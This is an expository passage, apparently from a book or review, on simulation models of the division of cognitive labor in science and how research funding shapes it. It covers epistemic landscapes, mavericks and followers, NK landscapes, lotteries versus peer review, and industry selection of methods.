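- Controls ignore everyone else. A control walks in a straight line across flat ground, with a 2 percent chance at each step of changing direction. She keeps going when a step takes her uphill. When a step takes her downhill, she goes back and tries another direction.
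- Followers prefer approaches that someone has already tried. If any visited square among the eight around her is higher than her own, a follower moves there. Otherwise she moves to an unvisited square, or stops if there is none.
- Mavericks prefer approaches that nobody has tried. A maverick moves to an unvisited neighboring square unless her last step took her downhill, in which case she goes back and picks a new direction.

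Weisberg and Muldoon measured how long a community took to reach both peaks and what share of the squares on the hills it had visited. Mavericks did far better than the others. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, in 80 steps on average. Ten controls found both in 95 percent of runs but took 6,075 steps. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12 percent of runs.

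Mavericks also seemed to help followers. A community of 400 followers explored 17 percent of the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28 percent. With 100 followers, adding ten mavericks raised it from 7 to 15 percent. Because the gain was larger with more followers, Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks led followers to better ground as well as exploring it themselves. They concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

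Even taken at face value, Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations suggest that everyone should be a maverick, not that a mixture is best, as Thoma (2015) points out in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*. Weisberg and Muldoon preferred a mixture because they expected mavericks, who can't borrow their neighbors' techniques and equipment, to cost more, but they did not include any costs in their model.

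### Two coding errors

Alexander and colleagues then examined the original program and found that two of the three rules did not work as described.

Under the published rule, a control takes a step at the start of every cycle, but the program left this step out. On flat ground, a control therefore stood still 98 percent of the time and moved in a random direction the other 2 percent. This made controls look like very poor searchers. For comparison, Alexander and colleagues simulated groups of ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill and then walked up it. These groups needed 249 steps on average, about one twenty-fourth of the time Weisberg and Muldoon had reported for controls.

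The program for the follower rule had one wrong comparison sign, ≥ instead of >. A follower should move to a visited square only if it is higher than her own, but the program also moved her there if the two were equal. Suppose a follower starts alone on flat ground and steps onto a new square. The only visited square beside her is the one she just left, and both have a height of zero, so she goes back. The same thing then happens in reverse, and she moves between the two squares forever. This explains why so few groups of followers found the peaks. The groups that did had members who happened to start next to a hill, which is why they were so fast, at 56 steps on average.

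Alexander and colleagues repaired both rules and reran the comparison. They also tried a strategy of their own, the swarm, modeled on flocks of birds and schools of fish. A swarm scientist tries to do work that is similar to her colleagues' but not the same. She veers away from anyone who gets too close, and otherwise turns to match the direction of the people around her. Scientists in a flocking swarm do both, while those in a repulsing swarm only veer away. On a hill, a swarm scientist has a 1.5 or 3 percent chance at each step of guessing the way to the top.

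| Strategy | Groups of 10 that found both peaks | Median steps, 10 scientists | Median steps, 200 scientists | Share of hills explored by 200 scientists in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | 75% | 109 | 48 | 51% |
| Followers | 79% | 110 | 43 | 29% |
| Controls | 100% | 93 | 32 | 89% |
| Flocking swarm | 100% | 133 | 40 | 99.8% |
| Repulsing swarm | 100% | 131 | 31 | 99.99% |

Controls, who ignore everyone else, now beat mavericks in every column. The swarms' near-perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because swarms keep moving after they reach a peak, while the other scientists stop. It is unclear why ten mavericks found both peaks in only 75 percent of these runs, compared with 99 percent in the original paper, since Alexander and colleagues reported no error in the maverick rule.

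They also checked whether mavericks help followers by counting each type's discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them. The community as a whole explored more with mavericks, but only because of what the mavericks themselves found. If anything, followers hindered mavericks, since 50 mavericks explored 19 percent of the hills alongside 100 followers but only 12 percent alongside 400. In the original model, mavericks had seemed to get followers unstuck, but correctly programmed followers did not get stuck.

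Alexander and colleagues show that Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape gives no reason to think a mixture of search strategies can help a community, though they don't deny that it can.

### Choices that depend on one another

That landscape is also an easy one, since anyone who reaches a hill can get to its top by walking upward. Real approaches have parts that may work well only in combination. Suppose a chemist has to choose an instrument and a method of analysis, and that the four possible combinations have these values:

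| | Old analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Old instrument | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New instrument | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A chemist who uses the old instrument and the old analysis is on a local peak. Changing only one of them would make her approach worse, even though a better approach is available. Copying a change that worked for a colleague may not help her either. Buying the new instrument raises the value of a colleague's approach from 0.4 to 0.9 if the colleague already uses the new analysis, but it would lower the value of hers from 0.6 to 0.3.

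NK landscapes, which come from theoretical biology, extend this to any number of choices. An approach consists of N yes-or-no choices, and what each one contributes depends on K of the others. The value of the approach is the average contribution:

F = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ(choice i and the K choices it depends on)

The chemist's table has N = 2 and K = 1. When K is 0, each choice can be improved separately and there is only one peak. As K rises, the landscape becomes rugged, meaning it has many local peaks.

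Alexander and colleagues simulated scientists on such landscapes. Each scientist reconsiders one randomly selected choice at a time and keeps the change if it improves her approach. In some runs, all the other scientists also adopt any change that improves one scientist's approach. When the contributions were random numbers, so that the value of one approach did not help predict the value of similar ones, this copying made almost no difference. With 96 choices that each depended on 16 others, scientists reached an average value of 0.66 whether they copied or not.

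Copying did help when the contributions followed a pattern. In a second set of runs, a choice contributed more when more of its neighbors had the same setting, so a change that helped one scientist would usually help others. Copying then made progress two to five times as fast. With 96 choices that each depended on eight others, scientists took an average of 253 steps with copying and 995 without it, and they ended slightly higher with copying (0.93 compared with 0.90).

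A colleague's success is useful information only if similar approaches tend to have similar values. Weisberg and Muldoon's model guarantees this by representing the value of approaches as a landscape of smooth hills, but nobody knows how far this is true of real research fields.

These scientists copy one change at a time, which makes it hard for copying to succeed. If the first chemist adopted her colleague's instrument and analysis together, she would get the full 0.9. Copying a whole approach is safe for the individual if the reported value is accurate, but the community may end up with everyone using the same approach. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, finds that a group can keep more variety and be more successful in the end if each member picks at random among the approaches better than her own, instead of always copying the best one she can see.

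### Explorers and extractors

Thoma agrees with Weisberg and Muldoon that science needs both people who open up new areas and people who work them out in detail. Her example is the Keynesian revolution in economics, where John Maynard Keynes supplied the new approach and younger economists such as John Hicks and Paul Samuelson supplied the formal models. She thinks Weisberg and Muldoon failed to show the benefit of having both because the followers in their model behave implausibly. These followers often repeat work that someone has already done, which gains nothing in the model, whereas Hicks developed Keynes's ideas.

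She also objects that scientists on the grid can see only one square away and move only one square at a time. If a step takes about two months, they don't know about work two squares away that they could take up within four months.

In Thoma's own model, nobody deliberately repeats a colleague's work. Explorers move to the unvisited approach farthest from everything others have tried, while extractors move to the unvisited approach closest to the best one a colleague has found. Thoma varies how far scientists can see and move, and measures how much of the landscape's total significance they have discovered.

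When scientists could see and move only one square, mixing explorers with extractors did not help. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had discovered 15 percent of the total, while a group with equal numbers of explorers and extractors had discovered 8 percent. At ranges of three squares or more, mixed groups did best, followed by groups of only extractors and then groups of only explorers. The advantage of mixing grew with the range, up to ten squares, the longest range Thoma tested. Mixed groups' results also varied less. After 150 rounds at a range of ten, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for groups with 40 percent explorers.

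Extractors need to learn of a promising discovery and be able to reach it. At a range of one, they can do so only if an explorer passes right beside them. When scientists could move anywhere on the grid, mixed groups still did best, but every group was slower than at medium range, apparently because the extractors all left the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

In mixed groups with a range of ten, extractors discovered more than four times as much per person as explorers, so a scientist who cared only about the significance of her own findings would not choose to be an explorer. Similarly, a researcher in the bandit models would rather have a colleague test the unpopular option. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may compensate explorers. That is plausible, but she assigns the strategies instead of letting her scientists choose them, so the model doesn't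 show whether such rewards would attract the right number of explorers.

### Herding on rugged landscapes

Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, makes two separate cases for a mixed community. In the first, he keeps Weisberg and Muldoon's smooth hills but adds a penalty for exploration: anyone who enters an unvisited square loses ten steps. After 200 steps, communities with equal numbers of mavericks and followers were on higher ground, on average, than communities of mavericks alone. Weisberg and Muldoon had expected a penalty on exploration to have this effect. However, average height favors followers as a measure, because a community scores best when everyone is standing on the highest peak, which Pöyhönen himself regards as poor coordination.

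His second case uses a new model that avoids this problem. Work on an approach uses it up, so each step yields a fixed share of the value that remains, and scientists who crowd onto one approach soon exhaust it. All 50 scientists can see how well everyone else is doing. Scientist i walks toward a more successful colleague if

αᵢ < Δs/Δt

where Δs is how much better the colleague's approach is, Δt is the number of steps needed to reach it, and αᵢ is the scientist's threshold for learning from others. If a colleague 20 steps away has an approach worth 900 and hers is worth 200, the expected gain is 35 per step. A social learner, with a threshold of about 1, sets off at once. An individual learner, with a threshold of about 100, ignores the colleague and continues to search nearby.

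Pöyhönen made the landscape rugged by scattering small bumps over it, which represent dead-end approaches that no minor change can improve. The table shows the percentage of the landscape's value that each community had extracted after 400 steps. In the last column, thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 100.

| Landscape | Share used up per step | Individual learners | Social learners | Mixed thresholds |
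|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1% | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| Rugged (200 bumps) | 1% | 7.4 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| Rugged (200 bumps) | 10% | 41.1 | 34.0 | 44.5 |

How scientists search hardly matters on the smooth landscape, but on the rugged one, individual learners get stuck on local peaks. Social learners escape because a colleague's success gives them a reason to cross worse ground to reach something better. But when scientists use up approaches quickly, the few who happen to find a hill can exhaust it by themselves, and social learners fall behind.

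Once one social learner finds a hill, the others also join her, and by the time they have exhausted it, none of them knows where the other hill is. Pöyhönen therefore replaced 10 of the 50 social learners with individual learners. With 100 bumps and 1 percent used up per step, this mixed community did clearly better, especially after about 500 steps. By then the social learners had nearly exhausted their hill, and there was usually still an individual learner on the other hill for them to follow. When individual learners made up more than about 20 percent of the community, too many of them got stuck and the community generally did worse.

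On smooth landscapes, Thoma finds a clear benefit from mixing strategies, while Pöyhönen finds almost none. Thoma's scientists can jump over several squares at once, but Pöyhönen's must move one square at a time. Approaches in Pöyhönen's model also run out gradually instead of yielding everything on the first visit. Pöyhönen leaves a detailed comparison to later work, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement. Both agree that a minority who don't follow the majority are useful only if the majority can see what they find and act on it.

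### Hidden peaks

On some problems the best approach has neighbors that give no hint of its value. Grim (2019), in *Modeling Epistemology*, describes a simulation of this case in which 50 scientists are spread along a line. Each compares her result with those of the people she is in contact with. If one of them has done better, she moves about halfway toward that person's approach. On smooth landscapes, the scientists found the highest point whatever their network looked like. When the highest point was a narrow spike away from the main slopes, the network made a large difference:

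| Network | Runs in which the group found the hidden peak |
|---|---|
| Ring, one contact on each side | 66% |
| Ring with a few long-distance links | 55% |
| Ring, two contacts on each side | 50% |
| Random links (10% of possible pairs) | 47% |
| Wheel | 42% |
| Hub | 37% |
| Everyone connected | Lowest of all |

This resembles the Zollman effect but has a different cause, since nobody in this simulation gets a misleading result. If everyone is connected, they all move halfway toward the same leader each round. The group then covers about half its original range after one round and an eighth after three, unless someone finds a better point on the way. The group is likely to skip over a narrow peak. In a ring, people move toward different local leaders and search a wider range.

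Grim, Singer and colleagues extended this to landscapes of varying difficulty in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*. They rated a landscape as more difficult if a scientist starting at a random point and only moving uphill would reach the highest peak less often. On difficult landscapes, simple rings again found the best answer most often and fully connected groups least often, while the order for speed was roughly the reverse.

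Another well-known model concerns differences in how people search. Lu Hong and Scott Page put 2,000 points in a loop and gave each a random value between 1 and 100. Each searcher has three step sizes, such as 2, 4 and 7, and checks the points that far ahead, moving whenever one has a higher value and stopping when none does. Hong and Page compared teams of the nine best individual searchers with teams of nine chosen at random. In a replication that Grim reports, the random teams won in 97.6 percent of runs, though by a small margin (94.8 to 92.5 on average). The best searchers tend to use the same step sizes, so they get stuck at the same points.

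People have cited this result as evidence for diversity in general, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court. But the result depends on the landscape. When Grim and his coauthors made neighboring points more alike, teams of the best individuals did better than random teams. Someone who has searched well before is likely to search well again on a smooth landscape, but past success on a random landscape is weak evidence of ability.

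### Noisy results

In these landscape models, a scientist who tries an approach learns its exact value. The bandit models have only two options, but a scientist learns little about either from a single trial. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, treats the two kinds of model as extreme cases of one problem, which can have any number of options and any amount of noise. She adds random error to Hong and Page's loop, so searchers see only an estimate of each point's height. She also divides some teams into subgroups, whose members accept one another's estimates but check everyone else's themselves.

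A moderate amount of noise improved the results of teams that did some checking. Two people who measure the same point may get different numbers and go different ways, so errors led to unplanned exploration. When everyone accepted everyone else's estimates, noise only made results worse. Noise also allowed the random teams to beat the teams of top performers on smoother landscapes than they could without it.

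Checking helped teams of similar searchers more than it helped varied ones. Similar searchers visit many of the same points, and if they trust one another completely, the later visitors learn nothing new. If they check, the team's estimates improve and its members vary more in where they search next. Members of a varied team visit fewer of the same points, so they gain less from checking. However, the model has no penalty for distrust and no limit on the number of searches. A real laboratory that repeats another's experiment has less time for its own, so Huang's results probably overstate how much checking is worthwhile.

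*Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that the models also assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on how valuable an approach is. Adding noise doesn't remove this assumption. If scientists disagree about what counts as progress, they may spread out across approaches even without any mavericks among them, because they value different approaches.

### Evidence from real research

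Nobody can draw the landscape of a real field without knowing the value of approaches that no one has tried. But published papers show which combinations scientists have made. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* examines known facts about how compounds, genes and diseases are related, and which of these facts scientists later connected to make new discoveries. In both of its datasets, scientists connected only a small percentage of the available facts. Discoveries accumulated faster when the facts were originally close together in the citation network.

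One would expect this if scientists mostly move to nearby approaches and build on whatever their field happened to find first. It doesn't show that they search badly. Some of the missing combinations may have interested nobody, or cost too much to test. Others may have failed in several laboratories that never published the result, so the published record doesn't show which combinations were never tested and which were tested and failed.

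Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher sets the problem. Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better solutions to complex statistical problems, reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. Groups whose networks passed on information less efficiently consistently found better solutions, as the simulations with hidden peaks would predict. This is some of the most direct evidence for the landscape models, but it concerns who hears from whom and does not test whether a community needs mavericks.

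The evidence on diversity itself is weaker. According to *The Diversity Gap*, quantitative studies in psychology and the behavioral sciences sometimes find that diversity helps groups gain knowledge, but often find no effect and occasionally find harm. The models would predict such mixed results from studies that combine easy and hard problems. To test that explanation, researchers would have to measure how rugged a problem is before they see which groups do well on it.

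## How funders change the split

Kitcher's chemists can change methods whenever they like, but researchers who depend on grants can change only if someone pays for the new work. Avin points out in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* that earlier models of the division of cognitive labor omit this constraint. In those models, scientists decide what research gets done, whereas in much of academic science a central agency chooses among far more proposals than it can support. Researchers have considerable freedom once a grant begins, but a project without one usually doesn't happen.

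A funder can therefore act as Kitcher's philosopher-monarch and pay people to work on a program that few would join for the credit. It can also fund a whole group at once, such as the 20 or so people that the rival program in the earlier example needed before anyone had reason to stay on it. But if one funder pays everyone and misjudges the programs, its mistake distorts how the whole field divides its effort.

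### Five funders and two agendas

Suppose that two agendas compete to solve a problem, and that exactly one of them will succeed if it gets enough money. Five funders have equal budgets. Each picks the right agenda with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and spends its whole budget on its pick. The chance that exactly j of the five back the right agenda is

C(5, j) · 0.6^j · 0.4^(5−j)

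where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j funders from five. The right agenda therefore gets at least one funder with probability 0.99, at least two with probability 0.91, at least three with 0.68 and at least four with 0.34.

The table compares this arrangement with others. Each column gives the chance that the right agenda gets the share of the field's money it needs.

| Arrangement | Needs 1/5 | Needs 2/5 | Needs 3/5 | Needs 4/5 | Needs all |
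|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent funders | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| One funder backing one agenda | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five funders who copy one another | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One funder splitting its money 3/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| One funder following the majority of five independent advisers | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

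If an agenda needs only two-fifths of the money, five independent funders do much better than one funder that backs its favorite, even though none of them is a better judge. They make their mistakes separately, so enough money usually reaches the right agenda. A single funder can do better still by giving three-fifths to its favorite and two-fifths to the other agenda. Independent judgment and hedging are therefore substitutes. Five funders who copy one another and don't hedge do no better than one that backs its favorite. If they copy one another half the time and otherwise judge independently, the chance that the right agenda gets enough money is 0.76, down from 0.91 when they always judge independently.

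Concentrating the money in one funder works better when an agenda needs a large share of it to succeed. If an agenda needs four-fifths of the money, five independent funders leave both agendas short 58 percent of the time and succeed only 34 percent of the time. A single funder that commits everything to its favorite always gives one agenda enough, and it succeeds 60 percent of the time. It does even better if it follows the majority of five independent advisers, because a majority is right more often than any one of them.

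A large funder may also be able to afford better judgment. If it picks the right agenda with probability 0.8, it is more likely than the five small funders to give that agenda enough money when the agenda needs at least three-fifths of the total, but less likely when two-fifths is enough. Small independent funders help most when the right agenda is unpopular. If each picks it with probability only 0.4, at least one of the five will fund it 92 percent of the time, while a single funder with the same judgment would miss it 60 percent of the time unless it split its money among agendas.

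Hedging does well in the table partly because there are only two agendas. Suppose instead that there are ten, that an agenda needs two-fifths of the money, and that a funder's second choice is right only 10 percent of the time. A single funder that splits its money between its top two choices then covers the right agenda with probability 0.7. Five independent funders, each still right with probability 0.6, cover it with probability 0.91. A funder that hedges has to know which options are worth covering, and several funders who know different things may cover an option that a single funder would never have considered.

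Choosing at random is a third way to spread money. If a funder tosses a coin to assign each fifth of its budget to one of two agendas, the right agenda gets at least two-fifths with probability 0.81. Splitting the budget deliberately is better because it can guarantee that share. A lottery makes more sense when nobody can list the options in advance.

### Choosing by merit and choosing by lottery

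Avin simulates this harder problem by adding a central funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's epistemic landscape. A landscape of 100 by 100 squares has 100 hills of random size and 50 funded scientists. Avin increases or decreases the landscape's size and the numbers of hills and scientists together. Grants last from two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist publishes the result, proposes the best of the neighboring projects and competes for new money with newcomers who start at random places. About one candidate in five succeeds, and the rest leave the field.

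Avin compares five ways of choosing:

- The ideal funder knows the true value of every proposal and picks the best. No real agency could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- Peer review picks the best proposals within two squares of work that someone has already done, and rejects everything farther away.
- A lottery picks at random.
- Under "old boys", the original scientists keep their funding forever and nobody new enters.
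- Triage gives half the grants to the best proposals near earlier work and the other half, by lottery, to proposals beyond it.

The two-square limit is based on an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, who compared the key terms in grant proposals with those in the existing literature. Reviewers gave the highest scores to proposals in which about half the terms were new, and scores dropped sharply once more than 70 percent were. Avin assumes that a scientist who moves one square keeps 50 to 70 percent of the content of her last project. After two moves she would keep 25 to 50 percent, and after three, reviewers would rarely fund her. (Avin puts the overlap after three moves at 6 to 25 percent. Repeating the same step gives 13 to 34 percent, so a few proposals at that distance might still get through.)

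The value of projects also changes over time. Once a project is finished, repeating it has no value. In some simulations, a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and raises the value of a group of dissimilar ones.

After 50 simulated years on large landscapes, the lottery usually produced more valuable results than peer review, and triage also did well. When all three kinds of change were present, both the lottery and triage roughly matched the ideal funder. One reason is that a project that looks best today may lose much of its value by the time the grant ends. Peer review did better when reviewers could judge less familiar work, but triage kept its advantage even when they could see four or five squares away. An earlier version of the study, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, found that selection based on past results slightly beat random selection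 on small landscapes, where there are soon few unfamiliar projects left for reviewers to miss.

Avin relates these results to a disagreement about peer review. In 1962, Michael Polanyi acknowledged that peer review sometimes rejects an original project of great merit, but he accepted this because the process also keeps out cranks. Donald Gillies replied that losing rare but important work is worse than funding some projects that come to nothing. The simulations support Gillies when there is a great deal left to explore. However, they include no cranks, since every scientist who gets a grant completes the project competently.

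The model also favors lotteries in other ways. Avin acknowledges that it treats everyone as equally able and gives no benefit to experience, and that major discoveries reduce the value of nearby work while creating opportunities far away. With a success rate of one in five, the average scientist in a lottery system would hold 1.25 grants and leave after about six years. This turnover helps the field in the model because it keeps bringing in people with unfamiliar projects, but in a real field it would also break up teams and waste years of training. Avin also ran only five simulations for each comparison, so small differences between the methods mean little.

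Harnagel (2018), in *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, calibrated an epistemic landscape model with data from scientific publications and empirical studies of peer review. When the value of projects changed over time, pure and modified lotteries again performed about as well as perfect selection. This result makes it less likely that Avin's finding comes from an arbitrary choice of numbers, though both models share the landscape's assumptions. Harnagel concludes that randomness in funding may be worth exploring further in pilot studies.

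### Small grants for everyone

A funder can also support unfamiliar work by giving everyone a small, steady income, as universities do with block grants. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that Avin never tests this option. Sakamoto simulates 20 scientists who share 50 units of money each round. A proportion p goes to the five who discovered the most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or, as baseline funding, to all 20 equally. Scientists who do no research for two rounds in a row leave.

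Newcomers replace them, and the results depend heavily on where they come from. In Avin's model, newcomers start at random places. Sakamoto argues that this fits people who arrive from other disciplines, while a field's own graduates tend to start near the laboratory that trained them. When every newcomer came from outside, lotteries and baseline funding did about equally well, and the best policy was to award 60 to 80 percent of the money competitively. When every newcomer came from inside, baseline funding was clearly better except in the very short run, and lotteries did so badly that awarding all the money competitively was better than allocating any of it by lottery. Baseline funding had a clear advantage when less than about a fifth of newcomers came from outside. Above that, lotteries did slightly better.

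Baseline funding does well in a closed field because it gives people time to cross unproductive ground. Let n be the number of scientists who share the noncompetitive money, N the size of the community and R the total budget. A scientist who wins no competitive money does no research in a given round with probability

α = 1 − n/N + (n/N) · e^(−(1 − p)R/n)

If she leaves after two idle rounds in a row, she lasts on average

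τ = (1 + α)/α²

rounds. With 40 percent of the money awarded competitively, this is about 25 rounds under baseline funding and 3 under the lottery. Putting more money into the lottery hardly helps, because three-quarters of the scientists still lose every round.

Sakamoto's comparison assumes that half the money always buys half the research. Sakamoto notes that a very small grant may pay for no research at all, in which case dividing the budget equally would be ineffective. Baseline funding suits a mathematician who needs a salary and a few books better than a laboratory that needs an electron microscope. A program that needs a critical mass of researchers may get nothing useful from 20 small grants if each recipient works on a different problem.

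### What real panels and lotteries do

The practical case for lotteries depends partly on how well panels can rank proposals. Sakamoto cites a study of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council by Nicholas Graves and colleagues, who resampled the reviewers' scores to create 1,000 hypothetical panel decisions for each proposal. Of the 620 proposals the council had funded, only 255 (41 percent) won funding in all 1,000, so the rest owed their grants partly to chance. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the US NIH's review process and also found little agreement among reviewers.

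Inconsistency among reviewers is a separate problem from conservatism. If reviewers disagree about which of two conventional proposals is better, tossing a coin would save them time but wouldn't bring in unconventional work. Triage in Avin's model increases exploration because it reserves half the grants for proposals that reviewers would have rejected as too unfamiliar. A funder that draws lots only among its panel's highest-rated proposals shouldn't expect the same benefit.

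New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced a grant lottery in 2013, with a preliminary check to screen out unsuitable proposals. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* mentions two other early programs, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants and the "Seed Projects" of New Zealand's Science for Technological Innovation. Supporters hoped that lotteries would save applicants from writing long, detailed proposals. But according to Sakamoto, Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants and reported that the time they spent preparing proposals did not change after a lottery began. Applicants may need a reason to write less, such as a strict page limit. The survey doesn't show whether the lottery led to more original research, which is the main benefit the simulations predict.

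### The cost of moving people

The five-funder example assumes that money turns directly into work on an agenda. In practice, the researchers who do the work may have to retrain first, as Viola points out. In the example of 100 researchers with diminishing returns, moving ten of them to the rival raised the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.71. If each mover spends the first year of a five-year grant retraining, the ten do the work of eight and the chance rises to 0.69 instead, so the move is still well worth making.

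Retraining matters more for a program that needs a critical mass. To get the work of 20 people on the rival program, the funder would have to move 25 researchers. If it paid for only 20, the group might be too small to survive once the grants ended. If the grants lasted two years instead of five, the researchers would spend half their time retraining, and the funder would have to move 40.

Hiring newcomers, as Viola proposes, avoids some of this cost, but only if they can learn the new approach somewhere. If they all train in the field's existing laboratories, as in Sakamoto's closed field, a funder that wants them trained elsewhere also has to pay for that training.

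### Which laboratories leave successors

Training alone can also change the split, without anyone intending it. O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2017) treats a scientific community as a population in which successful laboratories reproduce. Students adopt some of their supervisor's habits, and students from successful laboratories are more likely to get their own laboratories. The process could favor cautious or risky research, whatever individual scientists prefer.

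The model starts with 100 laboratories, of which about half are conservative and half take risks. Conservative projects succeed 80 percent of the time and earn 1 unit of credit. Risky projects earn more when they succeed, from 2 to 20 units in different simulations, but some laboratories are much better at them than others. A risk-taking laboratory draws a random number x between 0 and 1, and its chance of success is

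max(0, c·x² − 0.02)

where c ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. In each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. The one with the most accumulated credit in a second sample then produces a new laboratory.

O'Connor found that selection can favor risky science even when its average return is much lower than that of conservative science. When c is 0.2 and a risky success earns 5 units, a conservative laboratory earns 0.8 units per round on average, while the average risk-taker earns only 0.25. About a third of the risk-takers never succeed. But the top risk-takers can succeed 18 percent of the time and earn 0.9 units per round, more than any conservative laboratory earns on average. At the start, only two or three of the 50 risk-takers are likely to do better than the conservatives, but these few produce a disproportionate share of the next generation.

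Fiercer competition strengthens this effect. O'Connor represents competition by the size of the samples, since the most successful laboratory in the community is more likely to win when the sample is large. As the samples grew, risk-taking took over more often. This conflicts with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition for positions makes scientists more conservative. O'Connor warns against reading too much into the result, because the model leaves out the fact that young researchers often have to publish within a few years to get a job.

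Everything so far assumes that students inherit their supervisor's success rate. This is plausible for conservative research, where someone who documents salamanders can train students to do the same. It is less plausible for risky research, since Einstein's students could not count on repeating his successes. When risk-takers' students instead receive a new success rate at random, the best risk-takers no longer produce generations of successful students, and conservative science tends to take over.

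A funder that wants more risky research could offer bigger rewards for success, which help risk-taking spread in the model. But O'Connor points out that if students can't repeat their supervisors' successes, risk-taking stops spreading. In that case, a funder would probably do better to keep paying for new risky projects directly. The model shows that selection could make a field conservative, but not that selection explains the conservatism of any actual field, or how many risky laboratories a field should have.

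### How funding selects methods

A funder can bias a field by choosing among researchers who already disagree. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats came before most heart attacks, so doctors thought that suppressing them would save lives. The cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed this hypothesis in 1979 but was cautious. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and measured whether they survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

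Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he began working with industry, but the funding helped him publish a great deal, and he went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. His way of measuring success gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

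Holman and Bruner argue that this could have happened without any researcher being dishonest or even unconsciously influenced by money. They test this with a version of Zollman's bandit model. Twenty researchers compare a drug that works 45 percent of the time with no drug, which works 50 percent of the time. Their methods differ, so some overestimate how well the drug works and others underestimate it. Researchers run 50 to 100 trials per round and share the results. Occasionally a researcher retires, and the replacement learns a method from one of the others. Productive researchers are more likely to be the teacher.

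The company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look good, without ever trying to change anyone's mind. For example, suppose everyone runs 75 trials and five of the 20 researchers have such methods. A newcomer then has a 25 percent chance of learning one of these methods. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 44 percent. The researchers it supports also produce more of the evidence that everyone else relies on. In the simulations, even small amounts of company money made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment.

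The company had this power only when researchers used different methods. If everyone had used the same accurate method, the company would have had nobody to favor. Diversity in how a field measures success therefore carries a risk that diversity in its projects may not, because it lets a funder choose among the measures.

Independent funding can make the bias worse. In one set of simulations, a public agency supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials per round, and the company pays for 20 extra trials by each researcher it favors. Researchers with company support need only 55 trials of their own, so 90 percent of them qualify for public money, compared with half of the others. The public money then amplifies the effect of the company's choice. If the agency ignores company-funded trials when deciding who qualifies, its money makes the community more accurate. But agencies may find it hard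 to discount good work just because a company paid for it.

The mechanism doesn't depend on a commercial motive. A charity that sincerely believes in one way of measuring progress could have the same effect by paying the researchers who use it, and a second funder that rewarded the most productive people in the field would follow the first without meaning to. The two would be formally independent but would behave more like the funders in the earlier example who copy each other. A field can become a monoculture in this way even when its money comes from many sources.

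### The case for large grants

Large grants have several advantages, which *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) collects from the literature. Large grants pay for equipment that small teams can't afford and bring together people with different expertise. A secure income makes it easier to recruit good staff and to attempt work that might fail. Awarding fewer, larger grants can also reduce administration. When the NIH considered a policy to reduce concentration, critics objected that reviewing many smaller grants would take more work.

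Diana Hicks and Sylvan Katz observe that a few researchers produce a very large share of publications and citations, and that governments spread money more evenly than this would justify. If past output predicts future output well, giving the most productive researchers more money should produce more science. This is a serious objection to Avin's and Sakamoto's simulations, which assume that all researchers are equally able. But past output also reflects past funding, and a study of about 210,000 Japanese researchers found that funding was distributed even more unequally than publications.

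Even if the best scientists deserve more money than others, extra money may achieve little beyond a certain point. Aagaard and colleagues screened 3,567 articles for evidence of this and examined 92 in detail. Nineteen of these studied how performance varied with grant size. Seventeen found that larger grants had no clear effect, had a negative one, or brought little or no further benefit above a certain size. The other two found benefits but did not check whether these leveled off.

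The studies differ on where that point lies. Among 2,938 grants from one NIH institute, laboratories with more than about $300,000 gained only a little from additional money, and output fell above about $750,000. Among 1,755 grants for mental health research, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million. A South African program gave 76 researchers prestigious chairs, and each additional publication cost 22 times as much as it did for comparable researchers without chairs. Centers of excellence, which concentrate money in large groups, had mixed results. In Japan they raised output in four of eight fields. In Scandinavia, groups that were already very successful benefited less than groups with less recognition.

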